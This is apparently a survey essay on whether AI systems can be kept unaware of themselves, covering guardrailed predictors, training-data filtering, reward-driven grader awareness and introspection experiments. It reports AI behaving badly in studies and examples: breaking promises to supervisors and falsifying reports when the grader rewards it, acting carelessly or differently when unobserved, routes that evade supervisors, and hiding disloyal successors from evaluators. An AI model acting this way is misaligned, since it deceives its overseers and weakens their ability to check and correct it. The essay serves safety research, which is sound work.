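where Q is the predictor's probability and Q̃ is the released answer. The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means that somebody sets the variable from outside. A published forecast of 90% would make depositors withdraw money, but it would not be evidence that the bank was already weak last year. The intervention should therefore change the predictor's beliefs about the future and leave its beliefs about the past alone.

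Ordinary code can then use the replies to search for a forecast that remains true once published. Because historical data contains no effects of the predictor's own answers, Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which predictions do have effects. They also assume that the same causal mechanisms will hold in the future as in the past, so the predictor can learn how people would react to it from how they reacted to earlier forecasters. This might work less well if people trust the predictor far more than any earlier forecaster.

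The predictor needs a lot of self-knowledge for this, but all of it can be third-person. The network can treat "the answer that Scientist AI releases" as it would treat "the announcement that the central bank makes". Only the surrounding code has to connect that variable with the number the system is about to release. If the network then recognised the answer as its own, that would be a failure for the self-unaware oracle, but it is compatible with the argument for the 2026 predictor.

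### Training without regard to consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no update depends on what happens in the world after someone uses a prediction. The same rule applies when engineers choose between saved versions of the network. For example, they cannot release two versions to different banks and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because that version might have caused the bank runs it forecast. They can record what happened at the banks, but only as ordinary data for a later training run. They can still train the network on questions about consequences and penalise answers that differ from the posterior.

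The formal definition considers swaps between possible futures that share the same past and are equally likely under the prior. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Training that favoured one of two equally accurate predictors because of the future that predictor brings about would fail this test, since swapping the futures would reverse the preference. The posterior passes because a swap that preserves the prior and the past also preserves every probability calculated from them.

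Bengio and colleagues give an example in which requiring accurate forecasts doesn't stop a predictor from steering the outcome. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor with the goal of getting the counter to 5 could therefore forecast 3/4 whenever the counter was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above, without losing any accuracy.

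Left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them alike. If it gives a step to the right a probability of 3/4 at −3, it must give that step 1/4 at +3. The rule for reaching 5 gives 3/4 in both places, so the symmetry rules it out. It doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The protection this definition gives therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. A bank run and a quiet month are not symmetric, so the definition may do little to constrain a predictor that leans towards one of them. It also applies to the training process and not to every network the process produces, since a half-trained network makes lopsided errors anyway. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal property is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact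 relation to the plain rule about updates still needs to be worked out.

### The guardrail and the bound on dangerous predictors

A guardrail checks each answer before release. People first specify a harmful event, H. The code then uses the predictor to estimate how likely H is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system gives no answer. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it.

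Without a forecast, the odds of the bank run are 1 to 4. The self-fulfilling forecast of a 2/3 probability raises them eightfold, to 2 to 1. A guardrail that stepped in when a forecast doubled the odds would withhold this one, even though it is the only accurate forecast. The preference for avoiding bank runs is in the code, where people can read it, and the predictor does not need to have it.

The weakness is that the guardrail relies on the predictor it is checking. A predictor that consistently underestimated harm would approve its own harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a chosen limit. They then bound the probability that training produces one:

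P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R and C are defined by grouping all possible predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines because the overall chance is an average over the bands, but it is hard to show that R and C are small.

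For R, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns of conversation for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

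Independence is doubtful, because a single network produces all the answers from the same weights. Suppose one network in a thousand had a general tendency to underrate slow psychological harm. Such a network could make most of the 10,000 errors together, and R would be nearer to one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if harmful errors align with common ways networks vary. The argument is therefore stronger for harms that require an intricate plan than for harms that could follow from one widespread blind spot.

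For C, they argue that training contains no signal favouring dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band, but failing to find them would not prove that they are rare.

A fallback argument does not depend on C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and it is then safe if the posterior's estimates make an adequate guardrail. But this holds only in the limit, which no network trained in practice will reach.

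### Whether having no stake is enough

The 2026 predictor might well have situational awareness, one of Carlsmith's three prerequisites for scheming, so its safety depends on lacking the goals that scheming also requires. If training accidentally gave it a goal, it would already know how its answers affect people and could use those answers to pursue the goal. A self-unaware oracle with the same goal would first have to discover that its answers were its own.

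In 2025 the group argued for redundancy because agency comes in degrees and one barrier might fail. The newer design keeps some redundancy, since the predictor is still stateless and works behind a guardrail. But it no longer uses the predictor's ignorance of itself as a barrier, in exchange for forecasts that remain accurate after publication. That exchange makes sense for an oracle whose answers many people will act on, but less sense for one that answers questions about protein structure, because the answer doesn't change the protein.

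A predictor may also have beliefs that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of uncovering them "eliciting latent knowledge". The 2026 design addresses part of this problem by having a component called the Explainer propose reasons in plain language, which the predictor rates for truth. Bengio and colleagues admit that some internal knowledge might never appear in such statements. They reply that a hidden optimiser would either show up in the explanations or have to make the coordinated errors that the bound covers. That argument is much weaker if R is larger than they think.

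When more than one forecast would come true, one must be chosen, even if the predictor has no preferences. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing in a way that ignores the consequences, such as by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. The later paper lets the surrounding code (the scaffold) choose the forecast with the lower predicted harm, provided the criteria are explicit and audited. The system as a whole then has a stake in the outcome, but it is a stake that people chose and can inspect.

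The safety argument covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden aims. It leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate misuse of honest answers. It measures danger by the posterior, so it doesn't settle whether the data contains enough information to recognise a hazard. It also covers only a single predictor, so it would not apply if two banks each consulted their own Scientist AI.

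### When the predictor becomes part of an agent

Critics of the 2025 proposal thought it drew too sharp a line between predictors and agents. They argued that a program that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays its highest-graded move. Defenders replied that an agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so its outputs change if people plan to respond differently, whereas an honest grader gives a move the same grade whatever anyone plans to do with it. This difference is real, but it doesn't make the grader and the person playing its moves any worse at winning together.

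Bengio intends to build agents from such a predictor. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that an honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and that a system can choose its actions from those estimates. He said the same kind of mathematics would provide the same kind of guarantees. The paper published that July does not include such a proof and lists the safety of agents built on the predictor as outside its scope.

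Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a more cautious arrangement. For example, the scaffold might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. The system would compare these estimates with thresholds set in advance, and could refer the decision to a person. Lu and Bengio recommend surrounding the predictor with independent checks, restricted permissions and separate monitoring, so that safety does not depend on the predictor alone.

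In the warehouse, a scaffold might query the predictor for the movement most likely to get a box to the loading dock before anyone stops the arm. An honest predictor would account for the supervisors and might give the highest probability to a route they can't see. If the scaffold picks that route, the robot evades oversight even though the predictor has no goals. The predictor supplies the knowledge of how people respond, the scaffold supplies the goal, and the log of earlier movements supplies the memory. Confinement has then failed for the system as a whole, even if the network never identifies itself as Unit 7.

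The guardrail could prevent this if the definition of harm included evading supervisors. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. But they argue that the definition need not be perfect for their purpose, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor is not optimising against it. This argument is weaker for agents, because a scaffold that searches thousands of plans for the most effective one does apply optimisation pressure.

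Small risks can also add up. If each of 20 actions multiplies the odds of harm by 1.1, every one might pass the guardrail, but together they would raise a 1% chance of harm to about 6%. The 2026 paper suggests addressing this with a risk budget for the whole deployment, but leaves the details to later work.

An agent built on the predictor can search databases and use other tools without breaking the training rule, as long as it uses the results only as information for the current question. Its developers will be tempted to also train the predictor on how well the agent's actions turned out, since that is how they improve other agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that this would bring back the selection for consequences that their design is meant to exclude. Training would then reward the predictor for using its detailed knowledge of its own effects.

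## Whether restricted training data can keep a model from learning what it is

A Scientist AI may know that people act on its forecasts, because its safety doesn't depend on ignorance. A self-unaware oracle or a STEM AI has to stay ignorant, and the obvious way to ensure this is to leave the relevant facts out of its training data. How well this works depends on the data. Board game positions contain no information about who built the program that plays the game. Developers can remove enough internet text about a subject to make a model bad at it, but the remaining text still contains clues.

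### Choosing what a system can learn from

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed separating a system's ability to learn from its knowledge. He imagined a time when AI systems can build better AI systems but nobody can read what they know. Developers would then ask such a system to build the smallest program that can still learn new subjects (hence "MDL", for "minimum description length"). Facts take up space, so the small program would lack any that learning doesn't require. Vocabulary would go first, because it is bulky and easy to teach again. The program couldn't work out from intelligence alone whether its users speak Chinese or English.

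Developers would next teach copies of this learner one speciality each and record everything they supplied. Drexler called this control over inputs "knowledge metering". A copy that learned to design hypersonic aircraft would know nothing about politics unless its lessons implied something about it. Developers could also restart the copy from a saved state after every task, so that it couldn't combine hints from different tasks.

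Facts about a system's makers, like vocabulary, can't be deduced from formal knowledge alone. For example, no theorem implies that engineers retrain Unit 7, the warehouse robot, on Sundays. But a system might be able to deduce general facts about learning machines. Drexler expected even a minimal learner to keep some knowledge from the formal sciences, in which he included computer science. A powerful theorem prover might therefore work out what a trained program is without knowing that anyone had built one. Drexler also conceded that when the training data includes ordinary knowledge of the world, the extent of what a system could infer from it "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

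The AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) suggested a criterion in *Side-channels* (2022) that avoids having to judge this. Under it, developers would use only inputs that would be just as likely if the AI's builders had been octopus minds made of organosilicon, in a universe with different atomic physics. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet the criterion. A simulation of randomly shaped solid objects comes close and is more useful for engineering, though Dalrymple considered it riskier.

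The criterion works because of Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis that humans built the system and O the hypothesis that octopus minds did. After the system has seen data x, the odds between them are

P(H | x) / P(O | x) = [P(x | H) / P(x | O)] × [P(H) / P(O)].

If x is equally likely either way, the fraction in the first brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. A more intelligent system does no better, because the data contains no relevant evidence. Web text is far from meeting this condition, and so are the warehouse robot's camera images, which show boxes with English labels and handholds that fit human hands.

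Information must not reach the system by other routes either. Davidad proposes running the training as an exact calculation, with no clock, network connection or source of randomness, so that the result depends only on the inputs. Commenters objected that real computers are not exact. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory, and the way a machine rounds numbers can reveal something about its processor. Davidad replied that large computer clusters have between 0.2 and 20 memory errors per billion device-hours, while training GPT-3 took roughly one to three million device-hours. That implies at most 0.06 errors in the whole run, and a random error would carry almost no information about the world. The rounding objection is harder to dismiss, because rounding happens throughout training, but rounding mainly reveals facts about the hardware rather than about people.

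Even if the data meets the criterion perfectly, a system could still conclude that somebody built it and is scoring its moves, because that is also true in the universe where octopus minds built the AI. Davidad proposed the criterion to keep out particular facts, such as those of human psychology or virology, and it does that well. It is less effective against the vague sense of being graded that Carlsmith thought might be enough for scheming. A Go program probably never develops that sense, but only because it wouldn't improve the program's moves.

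### Removing text about AI

Developers of language models can't use such clean data, so they filter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on unfiltered web text. For the second, the researchers used lists of blocked terms to remove general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The lists flagged 9.3% of the main training data, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining text. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

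The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions drawn from articles | Questions drawn from textbooks |
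|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the good examples seem to have taught the model something general. Removing text about AI also helped, though much less. Guessing would have produced bad choices half the time, so the filtered model wasn't simply confused. But its answers on a personality questionnaire were closer to chance than the other models', and it scored worse than the unfiltered model on traits such as Machiavellianism. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

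All four models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using about two million example conversations among other things. This narrowed the gaps between the models but didn't close them. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the unfiltered model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The filtered model's advantage had been smaller from the start, and after post-training it still chose badly substantially more often than the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

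The study is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the filter deliberately left in basic knowledge of AI and the test began by telling each model that it was an AI. The study therefore measured what a model does once it has been told what it is, not whether it could have worked that out. The test also used two-option questions, and the action a model picks when answering them may differ from what it would do as an agent with tools.

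The results even count somewhat against confinement as a way to get good behaviour, because telling a model more about AI worked better than telling it less. Tice and colleagues do see a use for removing some kinds of text, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help it infer when they are watching. Removing these takes much less filtering than keeping a model ignorant of AI, and it removes the knowledge that a scheming model would most need. Filtering also had little effect on general performance in this study. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven general benchmarks, against 49% for the unfiltered one.

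### How thoroughly filtering can remove a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how completely a filter can remove a subject, using biology and medicine instead of AI. They removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The resulting models knew little about the subject and did as well as unfiltered models on others. They also resisted learning it during up to 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text. Methods that suppress knowledge after training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

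But the models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. This failure is limited for dangerous biology, because somebody has to find the facts first, but much more serious for self-knowledge, because ordinary use supplies them. People address an assistant as an AI, its standing instructions often name its maker, and a coding agent reads logs of its own work. A warehouse worker who asks a robot "Unit 7, why did you drop that box?" has told it that it is Unit 7, which is the one connection the filter was supposed to prevent.

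The resistance to later teaching probably doesn't carry over to self-knowledge either. A model needs a lot of text to learn virology because it is a large body of facts, but a robot that already knows about Unit 7 needs only one more fact, "You are Unit 7", to apply all of that knowledge to itself.

A STEM AI would need a filter that removes machine learning and leaves the rest of computer science. Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the closest test of such a separation in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they tried to remove medicine and keep biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because models can learn from passing mentions. GPT-2, for instance, picked up some French from English pages that quoted French phrases. A recipe website might likewise include a chatbot's apology that somebody pasted in by mistake. A document filter would have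 to discard the recipe or keep the apology, while a token filter could remove the apology and leave the recipe.

Filtering tokens worked far better than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford measured how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need 1/7,000 of the computing power they had used to match token filtering, and about 1/30 to match document filtering. The token-filtered model scored no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but its multiple-choice scores in biology didn't drop noticeably. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

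A finer measurement does show damage to biology, the neighbouring subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters and measured how poorly they predicted the correct answers to exam questions. In the largest model, document filtering raised this measure by 1.27 for medicine, about a third as much (0.44) for biology, and only 0.03 for general subjects. Machine learning shares much of its mathematics with statistics and optimisation, so filtering it out might do similar damage to those subjects.

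Glarou and Jaggi also tried active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical text they had removed. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to bring the largest model up to the unfiltered model's level, compared with 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, after filtering alone. The filtering-only figure is much lower than O'Brien and colleagues' figure, but the two studies used different subjects, filters and measures of success, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

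Suppression seems less suitable for removing self-knowledge. To do badly on text about AI and well on everything else, a model may have to recognise such text. It could then keep the concept of AI but stop showing it, and a developer testing it would have trouble telling this apart from ignorance.

The amount of text is also a problem. Tice and colleagues' filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the main training data. If it had missed one token for every hundred it removed, 465 million tokens about AI would have remained.

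### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year. These models come closest to a direct test of ignorance about AI, because nobody in 1930, for example, was writing about language models. But old text does contain the idea of artificial minds. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot", was available in translation by 1923. So such a model may have a notion of artificial workers but should have no facts about systems like itself.

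*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Some later facts still got into the training data. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from old books with a modern editor's introduction or footnotes.

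Post-training created a second route for leaks. Ordinary example conversations would have taught talkie what people now expect of a chat assistant, so the researchers made their own from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. Then they had a modern AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards those it judged better. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

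After the judging stage, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a web article. The judge passed on this modern habit through its preferences alone, without writing any of talkie's answers. Its preferences could also pass on the way a modern assistant presents itself, and no filter on the training text would catch that.

Duvenaud has said that talkie is "basically" unaware of being limited to old text. In *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Landymore quotes him as adding that, as far as the team can tell, such models aren't yet smart enough to work out their cutoff date by introspection. The remark is informal, and knowing one's cutoff date is a poor test of self-knowledge, because a model could work out either its cutoff date or that it is a machine without working out the other. For example, it could find the date by noticing that it knows of no events after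 1930 and still have no idea that it is a machine.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter about post-training in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913. The example answers used in post-training came from old documents. A program rejected any answer containing a word that didn't appear in the source passage, unless the word was on a short list of exceptions such as "the" and "this". A modern AI helped write some of the questions, but the model was never trained to give a modern AI's answers.

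Luo and colleagues asked several such models about historical events. Even with lenient marking, talkie showed knowledge of only about 9 of 1,025 events after its cutoff, and the leakiest version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of about 7 of 1,168. But the two models could describe only 53% and 20% of the events before their cutoffs, so they may have absorbed more leaked facts than they can produce when asked.

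The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first issue. Later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could therefore pass the filter, which is how the model learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 despite its 1913 cutoff.

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books from before 1840, and dating the text was even harder. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu then redated the books and cleaned the text, but a further check still found modern material, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a single medical classic. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed these remnants. A developer who wants to confirm that a model has never read about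 AI therefore has to check the training data as well as question the model.

These three projects tested what their models know about dates and events, not what the models take themselves to be. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design but on web text, which would be a good comparison for testing the latter. An experimenter could ask both models who is writing their replies, before and after post-training, then tell them that they are programs that learned from text and see which of them uses this fact in later answers.

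Talkie would probably answer the first question as a person of its time, since nearly every "I" in its training text refers to a human. It would then have a false self-model rather than none. Removing text about AI from a modern model's training data could have the same effect. A system that takes itself for a person might also pick up a person's wish to keep a job or stay alive. Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent this by rewriting their training text.

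### Working out what was removed

A capable model may also infer the missing facts from the remaining training data. Berglund and colleagues showed an early form of this in 2023. They trained models on third-person descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When a prompt then gave a model the role of Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The models did this only when the training text repeated the descriptions in many different wordings.

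In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could combine scattered clues. They gave a city a meaningless code name and trained a model only on the city's distances from other cities. Each distance places the city on a circle, and a few circles together determine its location. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without being shown the distances again. The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, discusses the experiment in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*.

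The same thing could happen with self-knowledge in the warehouse. Suppose the company deletes every document that mentions robots or AI before it trains the robot's language model. The payroll still lists too few packers for the number of boxes shipped, the electricity bill rises at night, someone orders dummy boxes, and software engineers are on the rota for aisle C every Sunday. Suppose also that the model initially gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a machine picks the boxes, and that each of ten such documents is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false. If the documents are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about even. Ten more would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. A filter that judged the documents one at a time would have no reason to remove any of them.

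Glarou and Jaggi similarly criticize filtering in general, because even a sophisticated filter only estimates which documents teach a subject, and a model can still learn some of that subject from the remaining documents.

So far, though, models trained on filtered data have recovered little of what was left out. Rathi and Radford's models didn't reconstruct medicine from biology, and the larger ones fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Talkie generally predicts descriptions of events after 1930 less accurately than descriptions of earlier ones, so it hasn't inferred much of the rest of the century. It could write a little code, although its training text predates digital computers. Given some examples of code and a function that shifts each letter of a message forward by five places, it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the function that shifts them back. All its correct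 programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples.

These results are less reassuring for self-knowledge than for medicine. Medicine consists of many separate facts, and cell biology doesn't determine the right dose of a drug. That machines can write text is a single hypothesis, and evidence for it is scattered through recent writing about schools, jobs and electricity. The models in these experiments were also far weaker than a system that could solve hard engineering problems. Such a system would be useful because it could draw correct conclusions from incomplete evidence, and the same ability would help it infer what its developers had removed.

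A model that infers that such machines exist still has only third-person knowledge of them. It would also need evidence that it is one of them, and a fixed collection of text contains little information about who or what is reading it. But filtering the text can leave such evidence. If every discussion of AI were removed from web text from 2026, replies would refer to missing articles, and lawsuits would have no visible cause. A capable reader might notice that someone had removed one subject and ask who would want to hide it from a reader, and a developer training an AI is a likely answer.

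No experiment described here shows a model reasoning this way. If a model could, a better filter might not help, because removing a subject more thoroughly can also make its absence more noticeable. Developers could avoid the problem by training on data that never contained the subject, such as simulated objects, proofs or joint angles, but a system can learn far fewer tasks from such data.

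## Whether training and internal signals bring self-knowledge back

A filter controls only what a system reads. The system may also learn about itself from the rewards it receives in training and from its own internal activity, neither of which has to include any text about AI. If it learns enough this way, a developer could remove every document about AI and still produce a system that knows it is in training.

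### When it pays to know who is checking

Suppose the warehouse robot also packs orders, and supervisors open half of the boxes to check them. Careful packing is slow and always earns a reward of 0.6. Careless packing is quick and earns 1 if nobody opens the box, but 0 if a supervisor does. A robot that is always careful averages 0.6, and one that is always careless averages 0.5. A robot that knows which boxes supervisors will open can be careful with those and careless with the rest, which earns

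0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8.

Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it favours this knowledge wherever there are cues to learn it from. Even an imperfect cue can be enough. If a cue correctly predicts whether a supervisor will open the box with probability q, following it earns an average of 0.3 + 0.5q, which is more than constant care earns when q is above 0.6. The condition for confinement fails here because the reward depends on whether anyone is checking.

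How much the knowledge is worth depends on how often supervisors check:

| Share of boxes checked | Always careful | Always careless | Knowing which are checked | Gain over the better blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

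A network that predicts recorded text fits the last row, since training scores every guess it makes. For other systems, developers can make the cues useless by waiting until the system has finished its work and then randomly choosing which parts to check. This is easy with sealed boxes but harder with a coding task, where a test file in the folder may show what the grader will look at.

The robot might earn nearly all of the 0.8 by packing carefully whenever a supervisor's trolley is nearby. This habit doesn't require any idea of supervision. But it doesn't help with other tasks, because a trolley doesn't indicate who will read a report or run a program. Working out what someone will check, and acting on that, helps with all these tasks.

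Suppose training doubles the strength of a strategy each time it raises the reward. A narrow habit starts at a strength of 1/1,000, and a more complicated general strategy starts at 1/1,000,000. After 20 rounds on one task, both have doubled 20 times, so the narrow habit is still a thousand times stronger. If developers instead spread the 20 rounds over ten tasks that each need a different habit, each habit doubles only twice and reaches 1/250, while the general strategy still doubles 20 times and reaches about 1.

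In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues describe such pressures with a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that with enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate even if it is very rare at first. These predictions are more worrying for general assistants, which developers train on a huge range of tasks, than for a robot that only packs boxes.

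A trait can also spread without causing any of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how much it varies with success. In a small simulation, reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action, yet a trait became more common if it tended to accompany high quality and rarer if it tended to accompany poor quality. Self-knowledge could spread this way if the reasoning that solves hard problems also tends to produce it.

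The simulation also showed that a trait can't change if no action displays it. If 10% of the robot's packing takes account of who is checking and earns an average reward of 0.8, while the rest averages 0.6, the covariance between trait and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the trait spreads. At 0%, the covariance is zero and the trait stays absent. That offers some hope for filtering, because reward can't strengthen a line of thought that never occurs, but it can start to do so once the share rises above zero.

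### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

A model that aims at its grader's approval is hard to tell from one that aims at what its developers intended, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' do.

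The documents described what each party likes but not how AI models respond, so the copies had no example to imitate. Højmark and colleagues did not just state the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and answer accordingly. They first tried the method on three models they had trained, each to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

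They then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during the run. The results changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another, so training had not simply made o3 more responsive to authority in general.

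The most worrying test was of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The growth was less clear on two of the four main coding evaluations.

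These documents gave o3 third-person knowledge about a grader at OpenAI and what it rewards. To act on that knowledge, o3 had to apply it to its own situation. In one transcript, a late version reasoned that it was ChatGPT, possibly in training, and put single quotation marks around its text because it thought the grader rewarded them. But the numbers would have been the same if an early version had been equally aware of being graded and had given the grader less weight. The experiment shows that o3 increasingly used such knowledge, but not that it acquired the knowledge during the run.

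The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One guess is that Olmo 3 had too little of this training. Training a model to cheat on tests does seem to strengthen reward-seeking. It raised the average shift in the grader's favour on one style feature from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

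The closest real match to the packing example is a result from Anthropic that Højmark and colleagues summarise. Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from those that were hard to cheat in, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so knowledge of the grader had been helping it earn reward, just as knowledge of the supervisors would help the robot. In the related Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

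Such awareness also persists in models outside training. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 acted on a belief that it was being tested. That figure doesn't show how much of this behavior came from reward and how much from text about audits.

### Detecting changes in internal activity

*Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as a model's access to facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data. If models have much of this ability, filtering their training data can't remove the self-knowledge they gain through introspection.

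In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for self-knowledge by directly altering a model's internal activity. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity as it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to its activity as it responded to a new prompt. In that prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" this way and asked whether the model noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported something connected with loudness or shouting before the injection had affected its text, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. With the injection at the best strength and depth in the network, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time, and Lindsey stresses that they usually failed.

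Another of Lindsey's experiments tested something closer to the knowledge that "this output is mine". Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and the model disowned it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. A language model can produce text without knowing who wrote the words in its context, but Opus 4.1 apparently had some way of checking.

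*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines where this ability comes from in open models. It reports that Gemma 3 27B, before the training that turned it into an assistant, claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After that training, its false alarms fell to zero, and it still detected some real injections. In Olmo 3.1, the ability appeared with preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the better of two answers. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce it. The subject of the answers hardly mattered, so developers could create this ability without meaning to teach a model anything about itself.

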